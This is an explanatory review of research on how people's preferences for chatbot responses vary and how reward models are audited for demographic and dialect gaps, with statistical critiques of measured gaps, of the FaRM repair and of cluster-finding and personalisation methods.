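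Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in worldwide surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. To illustrate the first dimension, Zhang and colleagues describe a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that affirms the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one saying that healing takes time.

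On the first dimension, the researchers scored a secular choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. They then averaged each participant's scores, leaving out prompts where the participant had picked the default answer. They scored the second dimension the same way.

In all five countries, scores varied widely, and substantial numbers of people fell on each side of both dimensions. Someone's country would therefore be a poor guide to their preferences. The 21 models that the researchers tested on the same prompts varied much less, which limits what a developer can learn from people's choices between the models' responses. The main analysis reports scores by country and not by gender, age or religion, although the samples are large enough to compare women and men.

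### What a single peak says about clusters

Despite this variety, the scores had a single peak, close to the balanced position. This is evidence that people weren't split into two opposed camps. If half of them nearly always chose the secular response and the other half nearly always chose the traditional one, the scores would peak near 1 and near 0.

It doesn't rule out milder clusters, because each score rests on few choices. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, which makes 14 per participant, or seven per dimension if the researchers divided them evenly. Consider two camps of equal size with these habits:

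| Response | Chosen by camp 1 | Chosen by camp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | 50% | 20% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Traditional | 20% | 50% |
| Average score | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With seven choices per person, scores within each camp would vary around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The two averages are only two standard deviations apart, which is close enough for two equal bell curves to merge into one broad peak. A researcher would see that peak near 0.5, even though the two camps have opposite favourites.

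The same lack of data can make people look more varied than they are. If everyone picked at random among the three prepared responses, about a tenth of participants would score below 0.25 or above 0.75, and people would fall on both sides of each dimension. The researchers could measure how much of the variation is stable by checking whether people who made secular choices on half of their prompts also did so on the other half.

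A score near the middle is also ambiguous. It could belong to someone who always picks the balanced response, or to someone who wants a religious answer about grief and a secular one about history. A reward that always favours balance would suit the first person, but a shared reward would suit the second only if most other people wanted religious and secular answers on the same subjects.

Even if people don't form distinct clusters, those at the traditional and secular ends of a continuum would rank the two opposed responses in opposite orders. Many people on both sides might rank the balanced response second, so it may be a reasonable compromise.

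### Where wishes and choices agree

What people said they wanted in general was a poor guide to their judgements in PRISM. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how well their favourite model had performed on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. Both ratings correlated only weakly with the importance participants had given the quality in the survey.

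There are several possible reasons. Someone who cares about safety may have talked about recipes, where safety hardly comes up, or may have found none of the responses safe. Also, factuality, fluency and helpfulness all had average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 in the survey. When nearly everyone calls a quality very important, small differences between their ratings can't predict much.

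The gap between what people say they want and what they choose is clearest for truthfulness, which people can't reward when they have no way of checking it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most errors. The sample is very small and the models date from 2023, but the result fits Bai and colleagues' finding about annotators who preferred responses with broken links.

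Judgements of safety also seem to have had little influence on choices. In HUMAINE, 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10 per cent of those on the overall winner, so most people who preferred one model must have had some other reason. In PRISM, participants' ratings of a model's safety were less closely related to why they chose it than their ratings of most other qualities.

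More people asked for guardrails than rejected them, yet responses that refused to engage received lower scores. People may support restrictions in general but dislike being refused themselves. A reward model trained only on their choices would miss their support for restrictions.

What people said they wanted matched their choices more closely on human-like behaviour. More people asked for it than rejected it, and participants gave lower scores to responses with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But these phrases, together with refusals and formatting, explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

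There is also some agreement about neutrality. Eighteen per cent of PRISM participants said an AI system shouldn't be biased or try to influence its users. This is consistent with the five-country survey, where scores peaked near the balanced position. That peak is weaker support than it seems, because someone can score near the middle without choosing balanced responses.

Women asked for friendliness more often than men did. In the experiment in which people looked for an embassy on a map, the estimated benefit of the friendly chatbot was positive for both sexes and larger for women, though the difference between the sexes was not significant. A plausible interpretation is that most women and most men would choose the warmer of two otherwise equal responses, but that warmth matters more to women on average. If the warmer response were also longer or less frank, that difference could lead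 most women to prefer it and most men to prefer the other.

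## Audits of trained reward models by demographic group

If women and men prefer different responses, a shared reward model may fit one group's choices worse than the other's. Researchers can check this after training by having the model score responses that people have already chosen between. They count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the person preferred, and compare that rate across groups.

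### Measuring agreement

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest audit of this kind. They grouped PRISM participants by nine traits and tested nine open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the participants' choices.

PRISM participants scored each response from 1 to 100, so the researchers converted the scores into pairs. Someone who gives four responses 80, 60, 55 and 20 has expressed six preferences, one for each pair. If a reward model swaps the second and third responses but otherwise ranks them the same way, it agrees with that person on five pairs out of six. The agreement rate for a group s is

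α(s) = pairs on which the model agrees with members of s / all pairs that members of s judged.

Li and colleagues measure unfairness by the largest gap between any two groups:

largest gap = max over groups s and t of |α(s) − α(t)|.

If a model agrees with women on 64 per cent of pairs, with men on 63 and with non-binary people on 60, the gap for gender is 4 percentage points.

All three rates are above half, so the model agrees with each group on most pairs despite the gap. Order reversals can occur even when the gap is zero. If a model matches women's preferences on half of the pairs that divide women and men, and men's on the other half, its agreement rates with the two groups will be equal.

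### Nine models and nine traits

The table below gives the range of the largest gap across the nine models. The last column shows how many models had a gap significant at the 5 per cent level. Li and colleagues left out people who declined to answer and a few mixed or very small categories.

| Trait | Groups | People in smallest group | Largest gap, in points | Models with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
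| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most and that gender and education matter less. This ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the traits with the largest gaps also tend to have many groups or very small ones.

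### How large a gap to expect by chance

Even a perfectly fair reward model would agree with some groups slightly more than others by chance. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement includes this chance variation, so it is biased upwards. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed this for several common measures of unfairness. When they divided 5,000 simulated people into more groups, the measured gaps exceeded the true ones by a larger amount. They warn that comparing the gaps for age and language, for example, can therefore mislead when one trait has more groups than the other.

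Agreement rates for the smallest PRISM groups are noisy. The dataset contains about 57,900 usable pairs from 1,400 people, or about 41 per person (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026, *What do Reward Models Memorize?*). At that average, the three Sikh participants supply a little over 100 pairs, which gives their agreement rate a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points. If a model agreed with everyone 60 per cent of the time and pairs were independent, the largest gap between groups would still average about 8 points for religion and 1.5 for gender by chance.

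But one person's choices aren't independent. If a reward model favours long answers and a participant likes short ones, the model will be wrong about many of that participant's choices. The six pairs from a single set of four scores also overlap. A standard formula says that the variance of a group's agreement rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per person and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same person. With 41 pairs each, a correlation of only 0.025 doubles the variance. The gaps to expect by chance then rise to about 11 points for religion and 2 for gender. The averages across the nine models were 11.6 and 2.5.

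Li and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if all groups had the same agreement rate. Tiny groups have little effect on the result, so the test avoids the main weakness of measuring the largest gap. But they ran it on the pooled pairs and describe no adjustment for pairs that come from the same person, which makes the p-values too low. If the true variance is twice what the test assumes, only one of the four significant results for gender remains significant, compared with six of the nine for ethnicity and eight of the nine for location. The evidence that these models agree more with people in some regions than in others is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for a gender difference is weak.

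Lum and colleagues suggest replacing the largest gap with a corrected variance:

variance of the groups' measured rates − average squared standard error of those rates.

The second term removes the spread that chance would produce. A version of this correction was tested on a model that predicts income from US census records. The usual calculation showed clear differences between ethnic groups and between age groups in how many high earners the model identified. After the correction, the data were compatible with no difference.

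### Women, men and 20 non-binary participants

The p-values also show roughly how small the gender gaps were. Women and men each supplied about 28,000 pairs, so a 2-point difference in their agreement rates would have produced a p-value of about 0.000007. The lowest p-value for gender in the audit was 0.00004, so the difference must have been less than 2 points for every model. By the same reasoning, it was no more than about 1.2 points for eight of the nine.

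The larger gender gaps, including the 5.6-point one, must therefore involve the 20 non-binary participants. Those gaps may be real, but 20 people are too few to tell. An agreement rate based on them has a standard error of 1.6 points if all pairs are independent, and a larger one if they aren't. The 5.6-point gap is also the largest of nine results.

### Unequal agreement without unequal tastes

Even a real gap can have several causes, one of which is that one group chooses less consistently. Suppose two groups have identical tastes and the reward model matches those tastes on 70 per cent of pairs. If the first group picks the response it likes less by mistake 10 per cent of the time, the model agrees with 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of its choices. If the second group makes mistakes 20 per cent of the time, the figure is 62 per cent. The 4-point gap is as large as many in the audit,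 yet no change to the ranking would help the second group more than the first, because their tastes are the same.

Ties could have a similar effect. Li and colleagues count a pair with equal scores as a preference for whichever response comes second, so groups that give more tied scores would appear to disagree with the model more often. Participants in Africa gave an average score of 71, compared with 61 in the Middle East, and people who score most responses near the top of the scale have less room to give them different scores.

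The groups also discussed different topics. A reward model may be better at judging answers about recipes than answers about religion, and it would then agree less with people who ask about religion, regardless of their preferences.

Recruitment can also create a gap. Verhoeven and colleagues trained small reward models on random subsets of PRISM and of Community Alignment, and checked how well each predicted the choices of people outside its subset. On Community Alignment, the predictions were markedly worse for people with no more than a secondary education. These people wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar subjects, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of education from other differences in that wave.

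Li and colleagues suggest that gender gaps are small because annotators are fairly balanced by gender, and that location gaps are larger because a few countries supply most of the labelling. This is plausible for some models, but at least four of the nine learned partly from the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 rather than people judged the responses.

### Group differences in the survey

Before the audit, Li and colleagues tested whether PRISM's groups had given different answers in the survey about what they wanted from an AI system. Overall, the differences by religion, location and ethnicity stood out, but the lowest of the 81 p-values (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶) was for gender and the importance of safety. Answers also differed by gender on values, fluency, helpfulness and diversity, but not clearly on factuality, creativity or personalisation.

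The test used one answer per person, so repeated choices don't distort it. Its result implies that gender accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in how highly people ranked safety. If most of that variation is between women and men, they differ by around 0.45 standard deviations, similar to the difference in how often they asked for friendliness.

Women and men differ noticeably in how important they say safety is, but the reward models agree with women's and men's choices almost equally. These results are compatible because what PRISM participants said they wanted did not predict their judgements well.

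### Scoring opinions instead of choices

Researchers can also audit a reward model without data on people's choices, by giving it opinions to score. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imagine being a member of each group and answer controversial questions, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, in up to 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers.

Answers in the role of a woman averaged −5.47, compared with −5.57 for a man and −6.02 for a non-binary person. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these gaps mean that the "woman's" answer would beat the "man's" about 52 per cent of the time and the "non-binary person's" about 63 per cent of the time. For religion, non-religious answers had the highest average (−6.33) and Buddhist ones the lowest (−7.23).

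These figures show how the reward model scores GPT-4o's imitations of people. A "Buddhist" answer might score poorly because the reward model scores Buddhists' views poorly, or because GPT-4o began the answer with an unnecessary remark about being Buddhist. Li and colleagues present a second dataset, of public statements from seven countries, as support for a regional bias, but it only partly matches the GPT-4o results. North American answers scored near the top in the GPT-4o test, while Canadian statements scored second lowest in the public statements dataset.

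In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The study converted the scores for each question into percentages that add up to 100, then measured how close these were to the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A separate comparison used the PRISM dataset.

Similarity varied more between reward models than between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the model. But the order of the groups by similarity tended to be the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models were most similar to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much less consistent for ethnicity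 (0.30).

Elle interprets the shared order as a social bias that the models have in common. The order could also arise if some groups are more divided among themselves than others. If a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, the scores convert to 50 per cent each. A group that splits 55 to 45 would then look better represented than one that splits 90 to 10, because its split is closer to even, although the model favours neither answer. Checking whether the highest-scoring answer is also the group's most popular one would avoid this problem.

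### Differences in the prompt and in the response

Some audits change a single detail and check whether the score changes. How to interpret the result depends on where the detail appears. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the same response under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. The score was about 0.24 higher under the white or male version.

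This is a level shift, so it has no effect on training that compares responses to the same prompt. But in the same experiment, the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the demographic attribute in the prompt. Training on those scores would teach a chatbot to answer people differently according to their race or gender.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared average reward model scores across eight groups. In every model it tested, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups differed significantly. Differences in average scores alone can't show whether a model ranks any group's responses in the wrong order.

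A demographic detail in a response can raise its score and so change the ranking. In an early example, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used the Starling reward model to score answers to questions about countries. It rated 99.4 per cent of other countries more negatively than the United States. Yet the chatbot trained with Starling didn't seem to pick up this bias, so a flaw in a reward model doesn't always reach the system people use. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the people in a picture help predict the scores that image reward models give it, and that optimising image generators for those scores changes which people appear.

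### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse response, and used rules to translate the prompts and responses into the dialect. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better response the higher score.

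All 17 reward models were less accurate on African American Language than on mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favoured a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but favoured the response that gave out a PIN when it was in African American Language.

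This is among the better evidence that reward models can rank responses wrongly for one group, because the content of the responses stays the same. But the researchers assumed that the better response remains better after translation, without collecting new choices from speakers of the dialect. The translations may also read unnaturally, since speakers who checked part of the method rated its output 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When the researchers compared the two dialects directly, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher in the translated data. In texts that people had written, only six did, and nine favoured African American Language.

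The models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether that is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect rather than standard English.

More recent reward models show no uniform penalty for African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten of them on reasoning problems written in both that dialect and standard English, keeping the same correct answer for each problem. Scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and higher with African American Language for logic and planning problems, but no difference exceeded 0.25 standard deviations. Because only the prompt changed, these results give little evidence about whether the models would still choose the better of two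 answers.

### Repairing a reward model

Li and colleagues also propose a repair called FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling). It starts with pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote in the roles of different groups and that the reward model scores differently. Further training then makes the scores more equal by minimising

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here a₁ and a₂ are two groups' answers to question x, and θ and θ₀ are the model's current and original weights. The first term penalises unequal scores, the second keeps the weights close to their original values, and λ controls the balance between them. At λ = 0, a model could minimise the loss by giving every response the same score.

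The researchers applied FaRM to two reward models. The second column below shows the largest gap for each trait, averaged over all nine traits, and the other columns show accuracy on a general benchmark.

| Reward model | Average largest gap | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B, original | 5.9 points | 94.4% | 40.8% | 49.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemma, 2B, after FaRM | 3.4 points | 88.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% |
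| Llama, 3B, original | 5.5 points | 91.6% | 84.9% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Llama, 3B, after FaRM | 3.1 points | 81.8% | 73.9% | 87.5% | 86.1% |

The gaps shrank by more than 40 per cent, but the Llama model lost between 5 and 11 points of accuracy on every part of the benchmark. That is a large loss for removing about 2.4 points of disparity, some of which was probably due to chance. The researchers also tried several values of λ and reported the version that did best on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are.

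A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the model better for any group, since a model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have almost no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the original models had fitted poorly and sometimes fell slightly for groups they had fitted well, which suggests that FaRM does more than add noise. But FaRM trains the model to score GPT-4o's versions of two groups' opinions equally, and its formula doesn't account for what members of either group prefer.

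*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) ties the goal more closely to people's choices by adding a constraint to the original training: the reward model must rank responses correctly about equally often for each group. This requires training data that labels each choice by group. The method also can't satisfy both groups when they rank the same responses in opposite orders.

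## Whether group labels predict individuals, and whether choices form clusters

Both repairs sort people by demographic group, which makes most sense if members of a group tend to prefer the same responses. Some researchers have tested this by trying to predict individual annotators' judgements from their gender, age and other traits. Others have ignored those traits and looked for clusters in the annotators' choices.

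### The ecological fallacy

In social science, the "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of inferring a person's behavior from their group's average behavior. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) points out that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American Language as toxic, but that this doesn't mean every white annotator is more likely to do so.

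Even a clear difference between group averages may be of little use for predicting individuals. In the PRISM survey, an estimated 30 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men asked for a friendly or supportive AI system. Most women and most men didn't, so the best guess for any participant is "no", which is right about 77 per cent of the time whether or not we know their gender. Knowing gender helps a little if we forecast probabilities, but it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who asked.

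### Predicting labels from annotators' traits

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether people's traits help predict who will call an internet comment toxic. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 American annotators. In their basic model, a shared language model reads the comment, and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. A second version adds a layer shared by everyone of the same gender. In a third, they kept the second version's design but assigned people to groups at random, to test whether any gain comes from gender or just the extra layer.

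The table gives each version's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, averaged so that toxic and non-toxic labels count equally. Scores can't be compared across rows, because women and men mostly rated different comments.

| Annotators | No group layer | Gender layer | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

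None of the differences between versions was significant, and the results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. But the basic model had already learned from about 17 of each annotator's own labels. The experiment therefore shows that gender adds little when a model already has an annotator's past labels, but it doesn't show how useful gender is without them.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that second case in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Meta's Llama 3 to predict individual ratings, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, ethnicity and education), an identification number, or both.

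For annotators the model had already seen, traits improved predictions on new texts. Each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding traits to the number made no real difference. For annotators the model had never seen, traits gave almost no gain over the text alone.

The two results are compatible because a model can use traits to identify individual annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model can learn how she rates without learning anything about Hispanic women in general, so the gain need not carry over to new people.

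The lack of a gain for new annotators is weaker evidence than the number of ratings suggests. To learn how a trait affects ratings, a model needs ratings from many people who have that trait, and more ratings from the same people don't help much. The safety ratings came from only the 104 *DICES* annotators, so a model could easily miss a moderate group difference.

### Past ratings, written values and demographic labels

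*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a person to a model. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short "value profile", such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers also trained versions of the second model that received demographic traits, the earlier ratings themselves, or no information about the person. They tested every version on people who weren't in the training data and measured how much each description reduced the log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the rating the person chose.

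The earlier ratings helped most, and value profiles kept more than 70 per cent of their useful information. Demographic traits gave small and insignificant gains on hate speech and on the *DICES* conversations. They helped a great deal with OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to an American opinion survey, mainly because of political affiliation.

That exception is plausible because party and ideology are closely related to the opinions the survey asks about. Sample size may also have contributed, since OpinionQA had about 10,000 respondents, while this version of DICES had 160 annotators, only half of whom were available for training. Homan and colleagues found combined effects of ethnicity and gender in DICES, and these can be real even though demographic traits barely improved predictions for individuals.

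The researchers also found that the best single predictor was ideology in the opinion survey, religiosity in the hate speech dataset and country in *DICES*. Gender wasn't the best predictor in any of the three.

PRISM was the only one of their datasets with choices between chatbot responses, and its results were too noisy to rank the methods. The researchers used about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, an average of fewer than six per person, so a profile of someone's values was often based on two to four choices.

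### Telling a model who the annotator is

Some developers add annotators' traits to a prompt and ask the model to judge as such a person would, instead of training a model on those traits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tried this on a part of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered for difficult choices where people's tastes matter. The smaller of two Llama models predicted 52.0 per cent of choices correctly without information about the person and 53.0 per cent with demographic traits. The larger model went from 54.0 to 54.2 per cent. These gains are at most about one standard error. Showing the models some of the person's earlier choices raised accuracy to 56.2 and 57.1 per cent.

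In a separate test on a sample of PRISM, the researchers used OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from 2025. Its accuracy rose from 62.4 to 63.3 per cent with nine demographic traits, and to 64.2 per cent with the instructions the participant had written for an imaginary AI system. The instructions were slightly more useful than the demographic traits, though neither helped much.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that adding demographic traits to the prompt can also make predictions worse. Its 23 models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales, and each model's spread of ratings was compared with that of real annotators. Without demographic information, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators, and were about equally close to women and men.

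The researchers then told the models to rate as a member of a particular group. Among models trained to follow instructions, this improved the match with White annotators and with men, but worsened it for women and for Black and Asian annotators. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where the average error grew by 0.14 of a step on the rating scale for women and 0.30 of a step for Black annotators.

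These models seem to have relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's and men's average offensiveness ratings differed by 0.003, but telling the models that the annotator was a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above average, and telling the models that the annotator was Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but telling the models that the annotator was Asian made them rate emails as more polite.

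Models without instruction training did better when they received demographic information. Much of this improvement may have little to do with the groups, because Occhipinti and colleagues found that the prompts tended to push ratings in the same direction whichever group they named. This helped when the models' original ratings were too high or too low. A developer therefore can't use simulated women and men to find out whether real women and men disagree.

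### How an algorithm finds clusters

Even if demographic labels predict choices poorly, people might still fall into groups that nobody has labelled. The usual way to look for these latent clusters is to learn several reward models at once and work out which one fits each person. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for data from a mixture of unknown groups. It needs an ID for each annotator but no demographic information.

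1. Choose a number of clusters, K, and create K reward models with different random starting values.
2. For each person, calculate how probable their choices are under each reward.
3. Assign the person to the reward that makes their choices most probable.
4. Retrain each reward on the choices of the people assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the assignments stop changing.
6. Do all of this for several values of K, and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the training.

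Suppose one reward predicts a 70 per cent chance of choosing the shorter of two responses, and another predicts 30 per cent. Someone picks the shorter response in four out of five comparisons. The probability of that sequence is 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072 under the first reward and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006 under the second, so the algorithm assigns the person to the first. If the clusters are equally large, a "soft" version would give the first a weight of 93 per cent and the second 7 per cent.

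Cluster assignments based on so few choices are often wrong. Someone who picks the shorter response 70 per cent of the time overall has about a 16 per cent chance of picking it in two or fewer of five comparisons, and so ending up in the wrong cluster. The result can also depend on the random starting values, so researchers should run the clustering algorithm several times.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a procedure of this kind in their max-min method when the groups are unknown. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes the version with hard assignments, which comes from earlier work by Park and colleagues.

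### Clusters where there are none

The algorithm returns K clusters whether or not the population contains any. Suppose that people differ only in how much they like short responses, and that these preferences follow a bell curve. With K = 2, the algorithm will split the curve in the middle and return one cluster that prefers short responses and another that prefers long ones. People near the split will end up in different clusters even though their preferences are almost identical.

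Testing on held-out choices doesn't solve this problem. Dividing a continuum into more pieces describes it more accurately, so two clusters will predict better than one. The table shows how much of a bell curve's variation the best division captures.

| Number of clusters | Variation captured |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 97% |

In practice, adding clusters eventually stops helping because there is too little data to tell them apart, so the number a researcher settles on reflects the amount of data. As researchers collect more choices per person, the best number of clusters should keep rising if the population varies continuously, but stay at three if it really contains three clusters.

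### Clusters of real annotators

Sorensen and colleagues looked for clusters with a similar procedure, but their algorithm searched 100 value profiles instead of training new rewards. It picked the few profiles that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned the one that suited them. In *DICES*, two clusters kept 60 per cent of the information that the researchers could draw from each person's ratings, whether through that person's own profile or by other means. In the opinion survey, two clusters kept 51 per cent. Eight clusters did roughly as well as a separate profile for each person. Clusters described differences over hate speech less well.

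The researchers suggest that most people in the first two datasets may fall into "one of very few 'modes' of agreement". A continuum would produce much the same figures, because the best two pieces of a bell curve capture 64 per cent of the variation and the best eight capture nearly all of it. (Information and variation are different measures, but they are roughly proportional when differences between people are small.)

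The descriptions of the two DICES clusters also suggest a continuum. One describes a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to it, which is mostly a difference in overall level. With four clusters, more specific views appeared, such as the belief that context and intent matter. In PRISM, one profile described a preference for simplicity and another for nuanced, comprehensive answers, so people with these profiles could well rank the same answers in opposite orders.

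Clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic label, even when there were no more clusters than demographic groups. But the clusters had an advantage, because the algorithm used some of each person's own ratings to assign them to a cluster.

Whether the clusters matched demographic groups depended on the subject. In the opinion survey, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm had no information about ideology. In *DICES*, the four clusters had almost the same makeup on every demographic measure. The clusters did not separate women from men in either dataset.

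Shashidhar and colleagues looked for clusters among 21 of the annotators who had compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. They represented each annotator's preferences as a learned list of numbers, divided the annotators into two groups by similarity, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models correctly predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of their groups' choices, compared with 52.1 per cent for one model trained on everyone. The paper gives no margins of error, and all three figures are barely better than guessing. Annotators in the Stiennon project agreed with its researchers far more often than the shared model predicted choices correctly, so the model had learned very little of what people had in common.

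The similarities between these annotators could also be due to chance. Each person is represented by eight numbers, and the strongest similarities the researchers report are 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. There are 210 possible pairs among 21 people, so if the numbers were random, we would expect about one pair above 0.8 and one below −0.8.

### People as mixtures of shared rewards

Continuous models don't assign each person to a single reward. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues give every response a score on several shared features, and every person a weight for each feature. Person h's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

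r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y),

where the φs are the features and the ws are the person's weights. The model learns both from people's choices, so nobody has to name the features. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far less data.

Suppose the features are warmth and brevity. Response A scores 3 for warmth and 1 for brevity, and response B scores 1 for warmth and 3 for brevity.

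| Weight on warmth | Weight on brevity | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The first and last people rank the responses in opposite orders, and the middle person is indifferent. A population could spread smoothly across all these weights, without clusters, and people at its two ends would still rank the responses in opposite orders.

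*Low-Rank Reward Modeling*, or *LoRe* (2025), a closely related method, learns K basic rewards and represents each person as a mixture of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If each person had all their weight on a single reward, this would be the same as sorting people into K clusters. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 lies between two clusters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights, so the model can represent two people with opposite preferences without learning two opposite rewards.

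### Results on constructed people

Barreto and colleagues first tested their model on simulated people, who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible combinations. After seeing ten choices from a new simulated person, the model predicted about 70 per cent of that person's other choices. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, two chatbots from 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompt.

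The researchers also adjusted only the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without regard to who had made each choice, to each new person. The adjusted model did no better than the original. A pooled reward model may therefore discard the information a developer would need to adapt it to individuals later.

In a second test, eight or ten existing reward models stood in for people. The adaptive model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases, but the researchers had kept only examples on which at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority. Both tests show that the method can detect differences that the researchers built in or selected for, but neither measures how much real people differ.

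### Personal models and real choices

A personalised reward model can provide evidence that people's preferences differ, because it should beat a pooled model only if those differences are stable. When choices split 60 to 40 between A and B, a pooled model can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. Knowing each person's history can't improve on that if everyone chooses A at random 60 per cent of the time, but it could raise accuracy to 100 per cent if 60 per cent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B.

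Zhang and colleagues compared a pooled model with several personalised ones on the filtered part of PRISM and on similar data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical users, VPL infers a hidden description of each user, and GPO predicts choices from a few examples. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from earlier choices and gives it to a reward model. P-GenRM, their own system, writes a description and a list of criteria for each new conversation before scoring the responses. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

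| Model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| GPO | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.3% |
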